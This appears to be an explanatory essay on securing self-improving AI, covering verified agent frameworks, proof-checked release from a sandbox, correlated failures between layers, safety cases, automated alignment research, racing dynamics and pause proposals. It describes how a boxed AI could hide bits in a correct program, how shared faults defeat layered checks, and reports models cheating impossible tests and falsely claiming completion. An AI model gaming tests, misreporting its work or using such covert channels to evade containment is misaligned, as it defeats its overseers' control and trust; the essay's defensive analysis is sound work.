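A proof that a training run stays within its budget, or that no agent can edit the update gate, can make a model's container stronger, but it is no reason to take the model out. Proofs work best on ordinary software with a short specification, and much of a container is software of that kind. The container also covers routes that the proof leaves out.

A developer can combine containment with formal constraints by proving that the container works, by letting a boxed AI release only work that comes with a proof, or by boxing the whole improvement loop and limiting how far it runs before people decide whether to continue.

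### Proving the container instead of the model

An AI agent only produces text, and a program around it, called an agent framework, turns that text into actions such as opening a file. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) prove properties of the framework and nothing about the AI. They use a verification tool, Dafny, to model the AI as a procedure that may request any action the framework recognises. If the framework responds safely to every possible request, safety doesn't depend on which request the AI makes or why.

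The safety policy is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) on the framework's state s before a step, the requested action a, the resulting effect e and the state s′ afterwards. For example, Π might require that if e reads a file, the file is in the agent's own folder. The proof compares the program with an idealised version that always obeys the policy:

1. The two start in matching states.
2. Whatever the AI requests, each step of the program matches a step of the idealised version, has a matching effect and leaves the two in matching states.
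3. If the idealised step obeys the policy, so does the program's step.

By induction, every effect in every run obeys the policy. A forbidden request simply has no effect.

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a very small framework with four kinds of action. The proved policy lets an agent read files only inside its workspace, use only approved tools, and take only a limited number of steps. Dafny then translated the verified program into Python so it could run.

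The guarantee holds only if the agent can affect the outside world solely through the framework. A sandbox has to enforce this, because an agent that could open its own network connection could act in ways the proof doesn't cover. Sandboxes also have flaws, and Moon and Varshney cite Copy Fail, a Linux kernel vulnerability that went unnoticed for nearly a decade. The framework makes such a flaw harder to exploit, because an agent limited to four kinds of request has fewer ways to reach it than one that can run any command.

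Moon and Varshney argue that their guarantee doesn't weaken as AI becomes more capable. That is true of requests that go through the framework, but a stronger AI will be better at finding routes the proof doesn't cover, so the total risk can still rise. The guarantee also depends on a narrow set of actions. If one permitted action runs any command the agent writes, the proof guarantees little, and agents doing AI research spend much of their time running code. For these agents, a verified layer could protect the logs, the model weights and the update gate, while the sandbox confines the code.

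### Letting proved work out of the box

Guaranteed safe AI allows the proof to cover only the AI's output, so the AI itself can stay in a box. Dalrymple and colleagues give, as one example, translating a program from C into Rust. A boxed AI would write the translation and a proof, and a checker outside the box would release the translation only if the proof was valid. The specification requires the new program to do the same thing as the old one and to be free of certain kinds of security flaw. The world model describes the inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do.

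This arrangement removes a serious drawback of the 40-bit limit, which is that getting even a short program out would take hundreds of sessions. If the program comes with a proof, the operator can accept it all at once.

The box is still necessary, because a correct program can carry a hidden message. Suppose the translation has 1,000 places where the AI can choose between two equally good names or orderings. All 2¹⁰⁰⁰ versions are correct, so the choice among them can carry 1,000 bits, or 125 characters. The operator can remove much of this capacity by deleting comments, renaming variables by a fixed rule, and destroying the proof once the checker has accepted it. Nobody should read the output until these steps are finished.

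*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) objects that people know how to verify almost none of the outputs they would want from a powerful AI, and that the checking mechanism would probably have vulnerabilities too, especially if people ever saw the output. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) points out that a physicist can usually program a rocket-steering method she has discovered, but not the way she recognises her mother. Similarly, an AI could release only the knowledge it can turn into verified code. An improvement loop could release a faster training program that provably computes the same result as the old one, but the trained successor would have to stay in the box.

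### A loop that stops unless people continue it

Suppose a self-improvement loop inside a box may build five successors, each with a fixed computing budget. A counter and a meter outside the box enforce these limits. The update gate accepts a successor only if it passes time-limited tests and comes with proofs of a few narrow properties, such as its code being unable to write to the gate. A person must then approve the next generation, or the loop stops.

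The cap on updates is most useful when the risk is growing. In the earlier example of a risk that doubled with each generation, the container would probably survive five generations but probably not ten. After five, the developer can have the newest successor attack the container, then repair any weaknesses it finds before allowing more updates. The cap is pointless if somebody raises it routinely.

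Counting updates doesn't measure how much the system changes, since one large training run can alter a model more than a hundred edits to its prompts would. The computing budget limits the large runs, although better code can do more with the same budget. Moser and colleagues proved that the time-limited tests can reliably find improvements in a measured score, but the tests can't reliably find improvements in the real goal.

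Hardware could enforce the caps if the software failed. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest AI chips that provably stop working after a set time, operate only in one location or shut down on a remote command. These properties are much easier to specify than the safety of a model. If the chips expired every six weeks unless people renewed them, the loop would stop even if a successor had taken control of the counter.

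The gate examines only the updates that the loop submits. Babcock and colleagues propose catching other updates with tripwires that detect self-modification without interpreting the AI's thoughts. Tripwires can also detect failed attempts to break a barrier, which makes it harder for an AI to build on its progress from one attempt to the next. But developers may ignore or disable a tripwire that seems to give false alarms.

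Human approval may be the weakest part of this design, given how readily Claude Code's users approved its requests. Reviewers with a week for each of five decisions should give each one more attention than people who face hundreds of requests a day. But the extra time helps only if the reviewers can understand the successor well enough to find a reason to refuse it.

### Measured safeguards without a proof

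In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tested limits of this general kind on a small scale. They had Qwen3-8B, a small language model, answer a question, receive feedback and try again, for up to 20 cycles. The model's weights didn't change, so the experiment improved answers without producing a new model.

The system has three safeguards. A "goal drift index" measures how far the current answer has moved from the first one in meaning, vocabulary, structure and statistical pattern. Constraint checks test for problems such as invalid code or invented facts. The third estimates the risk that the next answer will be worse than the best so far. The loop stops if the drift index or this risk gets too high, an answer satisfies none of its constraints, quality barely changes for three cycles, or the loop reaches its maximum number of cycles.

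The researchers ran 63 tasks of each type. The limit on drift was 0.44.

| Type of task | Initial quality | Final quality | Average drift | Constraint violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

Quality rose by 18.3% in programming and 16.8% in mathematics, but by only 3.8% in truthfulness, where 91 of the violations were fabrications and 48 were overconfident answers. A single violation did not stop a task, whereas a gate enforcing a formal constraint would have rejected the answer.

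Sahoo and colleagues found that the early cycles brought the most improvement for a given amount of drift. They suggest stopping after five to seven cycles, which supports capping the number of updates. The evidence is weak, though, because they report in one place that 27.5% of tasks settled within the limit and in another that 91.5% did. They also didn't run the same loop without the safeguards, so nobody can tell how much difference the safeguards made.

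A more basic limitation of the drift index is that it counts good changes as drift, because correcting a wrong answer moves it away from the first answer. If the first version is misaligned, staying close to it also preserves the fault. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge this second problem and describe their system as "necessary but insufficient". It could help people notice that a loop is changing unexpectedly, but it can't establish that a successor is safe.

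### What each arrangement survives

| Arrangement | What it trusts | A failure it survives | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container only | The sandbox, the hardware and the people who decide what leaves | A model with harmful goals that nobody detected | Monitoring, restricted output and slower research |
| Proof only | The specification, the world model, the checker and the hardware | A model that persuades people it is safe when it has no valid proof | Writing specifications and proofs, and losing safe work that has no proof |
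| Both | That no single fault defeats both layers | A flaw in the sandbox or a false assumption in the proof, if the other layer covers the same route | Both sets of costs, plus the work of keeping the layers separate |

The condition in the last row matters because neither layer will stop a harmful message if the framework's policy permits an agent to send email and the sandbox lets the framework's email through.

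### When both layers fail together

Suppose a sandbox and a proof-based filter each fail to stop 5% of escape attempts. If the failures are independent, both layers fail in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 of attempts, or 0.25%. In general,

P(both fail) = P(sandbox fails) × P(filter fails, given that the sandbox has failed).

The 0.25% figure assumes that the filter still fails only 5% of the time when the sandbox has failed. If whatever defeats the sandbox also defeats the filter half the time, both fail in 2.5% of attempts, which is ten times as many. If it always defeats the filter, both fail in 5% of attempts and the filter adds no protection.

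Even an uncommon shared fault can account for most of the risk that both layers fail. Suppose a shared fault defeats both layers in 1% of attempts, and each layer's other failures are independent. Both layers then fail in about 1.2% of attempts, more than four times the 0.25% expected if all failures were independent. Testing each layer separately wouldn't reveal this. To show with 95% confidence that the combined failure rate is no higher than 0.25%, the developer would need about 1,200 independent attacks on the combined system without an escape, and those attacks would reflect only the abilities of current attackers.

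Layers often share hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Babcock and colleagues expect a contained AI to run on many connected machines, each with its own enforcement software next to the untrusted AI. The AI would also need graphics processors, whose drivers are complicated and have low-level access to the machine. A developer can reduce the shared risk by running the proof checker on a separate, simpler computer. *The Singapore Consensus* lists the more ambitious goal of verifying systems from the hardware upward. That would remove many faults, but a mistake at the lowest level could undermine every layer above it.

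Layers can also share a mistaken specification. The owner of the water tank might install a gate and a float switch and set both to trigger at 100 litres. If the tank holds only 95, it overflows before either acts. A moisture detector on the floor would be a better second layer, because it works even if the owner is wrong about the tank's size.

A third common cause is code written by the same AI. Moon and Varshney used Claude models to write the specifications and proofs. They normally hid the framework's code from the AI while it wrote the safety property, which kept it from merely describing what the code already did. In a comparison where the AI could see the code, they gave it a document-search agent that didn't fit their template, and the AI left the relevant field empty. The safety property was then true only because it applied to nothing. The specification still passed all three of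 their quality checks, and Dafny accepted the proof.

Moon and Varshney propose an extra check for empty properties. But if the same model built the formal constraints and configured the sandbox, it could leave the same gap in both layers, by accident or on purpose. People should therefore write the policy themselves, which is feasible when it has only a few rules, and use different models to build the two layers. Even then, models trained on similar data may share blind spots.

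### A safety case is not a proof

No proof can establish that the layers are good enough together, so somebody has to judge the evidence. In aviation and nuclear power, developers present such evidence in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a report that argues from evidence that a system is safe enough for its intended setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments about whether a system is acceptably safe to deploy. The guidelines OpenAI published on 28 September 2026 apply the idea before deployment, to frontier reinforcement learning runs.

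卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that the safety case has to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. During training, OpenAI wants agents to find and repair environments that reward cheating, and developers to track whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Security testers should keep attacking the sandbox and the infrastructure beneath it, and the company should store tamper-proof records of what agents did. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the affected training run should pause automatically.

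Somebody must also challenge the safety case by looking for weaknesses, independently assessing the risk, and writing a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If a new vulnerability might invalidate the case, the company should start a plan to pause all affected runs. Internal oversight bodies must have enough access to check the case.

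凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports a guideline that developers should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading other models. This is especially relevant to self-improvement because switching off a misaligned model doesn't remove its influence if it has already helped train its successor.

A safety case can include a proof, but most of it has to rely on other evidence. Suppose a developer argues that a model can't reach the internet. A proof might show that the network software blocks every connection, an inspection might show that the machines run that software, and testers might attack the system and find no other route. Any of this evidence could be misleading. If the argument needs four independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all four are true is only about 81%. A formal proof can have a million steps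 without losing certainty in this way, because a checker confirms that each step follows from the last. But the proof can't establish that the developer installed the right software.

The people who review the case can also fail together. Three leaders with separate vetoes provide less protection than they seem to if they all read the same document, work for the same company and want the same model to succeed. The dissent report should help, particularly if its writer can run new tests instead of having to rely on the training team's evidence.

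### False confidence and extra cost

One objection is that a partial proof could make people careless. A developer might call an agent "formally verified" when the proof covers only which folders it can read, and then give it more access. Suppose the second layer reduces the chance of escape from 5% to 0.25% per attempt. If the extra access leads the agent to make twenty times as many attempts, the chance of at least one escape is back to about 5%.

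Defenders of using both can reply that a container without a proof also creates false confidence, especially after a few successful generations. A proof at least comes with assumptions that reviewers can list and test. Moon and Varshney, for example, note that a system with a valid proof could still fail if an effect bypasses the framework or the policy omits something that matters. This reply is persuasive only if the developer still treats the AI as untrusted. The safest rule would be never to relax the sandbox on the basis of a proof about a different layer.

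The other objection is that two systems cost more than one and give engineers more to maintain. OpenAI's new monitoring already adds computing overhead, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Proofs would add more. A new layer can also have bugs. But if every output must pass both layers, and the new layer has no outside connection or special privileges, a bug in it can't release anything the old layer would have blocked.

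A small verified layer seems to require a manageable amount of computing. Moon and Varshney's AI used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens per run to produce the specifications and proofs, and Dafny verified each path through the framework in at most 2.5 seconds. Tegmark and Omohundro add that an operating system could record which programs it has already checked, so it would check each one only once. Babcock and colleagues expect responsible developers to accept safeguards that keep costs within the same order of magnitude, even when facing competition.

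The larger drawback is that the AI is allowed to do less. An agent with four permitted actions is far less useful for research than one that can run any program. Developers can limit this loss by using proofs only where a few actions are enough, such as for reading the model weights, changing the update gate or requesting more computing power. The research itself can run in the sandbox.

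## The case that neither is enough to begin

Even if a developer secured the sandbox, proved its most important parts correct and capped the number of generations, it could still be wrong to start full recursive self-improvement, in which nobody approves each successor. Some critics say the AI's own aims must be right first, because they expect any outside limit to fail against a much more capable mind. Others claim only that nobody can yet state the conditions for a safe start.

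### If the aims are wrong

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put the AI's aims first in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The case for this is that every safeguard has gaps. A sandbox has flaws nobody has found, and a proof covers only what its world model includes. An AI that shares its developers' aims has no reason to exploit these gaps, but one with different aims gets better at finding them with every improvement, while the developers can close only the ones they think of.

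Conitzer quotes a passage from the book's story of an AI takeover. The AI ends up thinking in "something of a different language", which differs from ours in content, as the language of science differs from that of folk theory, so guardrails that look for bad thoughts miss them. A story can't establish that this would happen, but OpenAI's detectors, for example, do depend on recognising suspicious activity inside the model.

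AI developers have conceded part of the argument. *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, published by Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, MIRI, quotes OpenAI researchers who wrote in 2023 that people won't be able to reliably supervise AI much smarter than themselves, so then-current alignment methods would not scale to superintelligence. In November 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute told the prime minister that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The lack of evidence doesn't mean the techniques will fail, but the burden of proof is on a developer that wants to start the self-improvement loop.

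The claim that outside limits always fail is too strong, because a channel limited to forty bits can carry only forty bits, however intelligent the system using it. But a self-improvement loop can't run through such a narrow channel, so the argument against outside limits does apply to the looser containers that developers would use for it. The argument is less convincing if each successor is only slightly more capable than the last, because people might then use the previous model to help them keep up.

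### A spreadsheet full of conditions

The leader of Conitzer's working group wanted its conditions for going ahead to be specific, concrete and achievable. One person declined to take part because he couldn't imagine any reasonable list. The others were sceptical too, but they filled a spreadsheet over two sessions.

Their conditions varied widely. A fairly simple one was to reduce software vulnerabilities so that the world could better withstand attacks. A much harder one was to understand deeply how to align more advanced AI with what is good for humanity. Another, between these in difficulty, was to make sure that the AI wouldn't take over most of the universe by sending out space probes. Conitzer doesn't think this was a joke.

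Conitzer thinks the conditions varied so much because people were imagining different outcomes. The process might fizzle out and produce only somewhat better AI. If it takes off, he sees three levels of what the group imagined:

1. A supercharged version of today's AI hacks systems and proves theorems far more easily, but affects the physical world only through the kinds of connection that already exist.
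2. AI acts in the physical world more directly, perhaps by running factories and the robots they make, but still reasons in terms that people can understand.
3. AI thinks in concepts that people can't grasp. Even if it wanted their opinion, they couldn't give useful feedback. Conitzer compares this to asking a dog whether its owner should move to Japan or Turkey.

Each level calls for different preparations. Better cybersecurity would help against a supercharged hacker, but much less against AI that builds its own factories. At the third level, people might be unable to specify what a proof should show, because they would lack the concepts to describe what the AI was doing. Conitzer isn't sure how anyone would argue that the second level is likely and the third is not. He wants people to be able to think clearly about these questions before anyone starts.

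Conitzer's argument only requires that nobody has stated the conditions yet, and the spreadsheet supports that, though two sessions of a sceptical group are weak evidence that nobody could ever state them.

### Letting AI do the alignment research

If people can't keep up with the loop, AI might do the alignment research for them. Developers would first confirm that a model isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). Copies of that model would then help people work out how to align the next model and estimate the chance that it schemes. If that chance were low enough, the next model would join the research, and people would hand over more of the work with each generation. Developers would hope that, if each new model were only a small step beyond the last, the old model's research would still apply to it.

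Conitzer considers fully automated alignment research a contradiction in terms, because creating the AI that does the research is itself alignment work. It is the last such work that people do, and they have to get it right. He thinks automated research is better than nothing if somebody is going to start the loop anyway, but he calls relying on it a "Hail Mary" approach.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute make the most detailed objection in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They set aside the danger that a scheming AI would sabotage the research, and argue that even an AI that isn't scheming could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment. Experts can check the answers to some research tasks, such as proving a theorem, but other tasks have no clear criteria, and people make systematic errors when judging them.

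One difficulty is deciding what a test reveals about alignment. Researchers can't safely test a powerful AI by giving it the chance to do serious harm. They have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how far the results apply to the model they care about.

Combining evidence is also difficult. Suppose ten papers each suggest that the next model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten depend on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, that chance is at least 5%. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written research to share more errors than human research does, because copies of a model have the same weights and training.

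They also expect the errors to be harder to catch. Training an AI to win human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. An AI can also make mistakes that no person would, such as giving a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Models already misreport their work. When a coding task was impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples.

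Scientists in other fields also make bad judgements, but later experiments often correct them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. An overconfident safety assessment, however, could lead to the release of a misaligned AI before anyone found the mistake.

Bowkis and colleagues discuss two possible solutions. Developers could train AI on similar tasks that people can judge and hope the skill carries over, but this is hard to confirm when people can't judge the harder tasks. They could also break a hard task into easier pieces, but some pieces would still need difficult judgements, and existing methods don't handle pieces whose errors are related. Bowkis and colleagues treat these problems as open rather than unsolvable. They suggest testing AI on research that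 people completed after the AI's training data ends, so that the right answer is known.

Anthropic's own experiment gives supporters some encouragement. It tested how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Each method was scored on the gap in performance between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers, by how much of that gap it closed. According to Anthropic, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while Claude agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, at a cost of about $18,000. But the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. People had also chosen the score the agents worked towards, so the agents' success doesn't show whether they can judge if a score measures safety.

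### If a rival starts anyway

A developer may accept all these doubts and still argue that it should start, because a rival will start if it doesn't. Conitzer tests this argument with a game between two developers. Starting the loop is worth 1 to the developer that starts it and 0 to the other. Each loop also causes expected damage r to both. For example, if a catastrophe would harm a developer 100 times as much as starting the loop benefits it, a 1% chance of catastrophe makes r equal to 1.

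Suppose the damage from two loops adds up. If the rival starts, a developer gets 1 − 2r by starting too and −r by refraining. If the rival refrains, the developer gets 1 − r by starting and 0 by refraining. Either way, starting is better by 1 − r, so each developer will start whenever r is below 1. But when both start, each gets 1 − 2r, which is negative if r is above 1/2, so both would have been better off if neither had started. The game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma when r is between 1/2 and 1. The table gives one developer's payoffs for the values Conitzer uses.

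| Damage | Both start | Only this developer starts | Only the rival starts | Neither starts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up, r = 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 0 | Both start and both gain |
| Adds up, r = 3/4 | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 | 0 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Adds up, r = 3/2 | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 | Neither should start |
| Doesn't add up, r = 3/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 | Stag Hunt |

The last row assumes that a second loop adds no risk, which would be true if self-improvement either always ended humanity or never did. A developer should then refrain if its rival refrains, but it might as well start if its rival starts, because the danger is there anyway. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, a game in which both players do best by cooperating but a player who cooperates alone does worst.

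Conitzer thinks the truth is probably between these extremes. If a second loop did half as much damage as the first, the game would be a Prisoner's Dilemma for r between 2/3 and 1 and a Stag Hunt for r between 1 and 2. If r were above 2, neither developer should start, whatever the other does.

He compares the Stag Hunt to two tenants who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one tenant lights candles, the other is no safer for not lighting any, so both may end up doing it. It would be strange for them to start out lighting large candles, but they might have grown used to tiny ones before the shops switched to large ones. Similarly, developers who got used to racing with weaker AI may keep racing after the risk has grown.

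The argument about rivals is therefore sometimes correct, but it supports an agreement at least as strongly as it supports starting. Reliable verification could be enough in a Stag Hunt, because a developer that trusts its rival to refrain has no reason to cheat. An agreement also needs penalties in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each developer gains by cheating. The game assumes that developers agree about the risk, but one that believes r is 1/4 will start whatever its rival does, even if r is actually 3/2. The game also leaves out any extra harm from falling behind a hostile rival, which would make refraining alone even less attractive.

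### A loop that is already partly running

Another reply is that there is no longer a button to refuse to press. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) reports that an OpenAI employee said the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models, with people directing the experiments and AI running them. Conitzer agrees that the button is a simplification, but points out that people could create a clear decision point by defining a red line.

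People were still making important decisions in the spring of 2026. Anthropic had its models propose a next step at 129 moments when its researchers had chosen poorly. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of the previous November. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. Models have improved since then, but these results suggest that removing the last human decisions would have been a substantial further step.

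Anthropic also expects bottlenecks outside the laboratory to limit how fast most people's lives change. Even with more intelligence, people would still have to wait decades to see what a drug does over decades of use, and wait for elections to be held. The company cites Amdahl's law, by which the parts of a process that don't speed up limit how much faster the whole process can become. If a tenth of the work can't go faster, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast.

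These bottlenecks are a good reason to doubt that factories and medicine would change overnight. Conitzer notes that Anthropic's description doesn't fit his third level, and perhaps not even his second. But drug trials and elections don't slow the loop inside the laboratory, where it could still produce a model that its developers can't control. The remaining bottleneck there may be human review, which a developer in a hurry would be tempted to remove. Anthropic says that alignment is among the things it is least certain about if AI builds its own successors. Rare misalignment could become more frequent and harder to understand with each generation, until people lose control.

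Some critics doubt that the loop will take off. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calls it speculative and notes that Anthropic commissioned METR's estimate of its acceleration and was about to sell shares to the public. If the loop would stall, starting it would be less dangerous, but a developer would also lose little by waiting.

### Slowing down, pausing or stopping

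In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says that slowing AI development would probably be good if it gave people more time to prepare, but could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. The company therefore wants the world to have the option of a coordinated slowdown or pause, and expects it would join one if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

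Such a pause would need well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. That is difficult because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a developer that secretly continued could take the lead. The agreement would also have to settle what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Countries have built verification systems for nuclear missiles and other technologies, but those took decades. One company can pause immediately, as OpenAI did twice in 2026, but Anthropic thinks a lone pause mainly changes who is ahead.

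By September the company's chief executive wanted to go further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI capabilities must advance more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. In November he announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it to improve later ones. The wait could get longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic is also delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

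Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this wholly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down isn't enough and the driver has to stop. He supposes the loop might need six more generations to reach a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days total 12 weeks, and six waits of 60 to 90 days total about 12 to 18 months.

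A wait could still give the developer time to test the container against the new model. But two weeks is very little time to repair any flaws this testing reveals, and older models can keep working on the successor in the meantime.

### Where to draw the line

A ban or pause has to distinguish self-improvement from the ordinary use of AI in research. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether a coding agent improving a training pipeline counts as self-improvement, or an agent running experiments and selecting the best results. Lawmakers would have to answer such questions to enforce the bill planned by US congressman Ro Khanna. According to Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, the bill would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and add criminal penalties.

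Lorica considers it more practical to require laboratories to evaluate each internal model before using it to develop a successor. This requirement avoids the need to define the whole loop, but someone still has to set the criteria and decide whether a model passes.

The Institute for Security and Technology says there are no agreed signals for when self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring. It has an initial grant of $875,000 for work that includes identifying risk thresholds and planning how to respond when a system crosses one. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the first in a series, asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and which configurations need stronger safeguards. Configuration matters because the same model is more dangerous when it controls a training cluster than when it suggests code to an engineer.

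A Chinese commentary, Huxiu's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), proposes five levels, with stricter rules as AI does more of the work.

| Level | What the AI does | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives ordinary help with research | No extra limits |
| 2 | Optimises automatically towards a fixed goal | Isolation and stored logs |
| 3 | Proposes its own hypotheses and changes the system's structure | Limited resources and permissions, with mandatory outside tests |
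| 4 | Does most of the research and development | A special licence and continuous audits |
| 5 | Completes the whole self-improvement loop | No unsupervised development, and the strictest security and joint international evaluation for every experiment |

The proposal would also bar any single system from both making changes and evaluating them, and would require people to approve every major change. Under these rules, a developer could keep many of the benefits of automation without starting full self-improvement. But a laboratory can move from level 3 to level 4 through many small changes, none of which looks like a decision to change levels. Regulators would need to reassess the whole process regularly, since checking each new tool separately could miss the shift.

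The British government has started from a broader principle, that humans must always retain control over AI systems. Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree to it on 30 November 2026. The announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good. Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's 2027 presidency, and the AI Security Institute will publish details of proposed international standards before the group's next meeting.

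This principle would rule out a loop that runs without human control, but it doesn't define control. A person who approves every successor because the AI recommends it is still formally in control. To prevent that, the standards would have to specify what evidence reviewers must get from outside the loop, and give reviewers the power to stop the loop when that evidence is missing.
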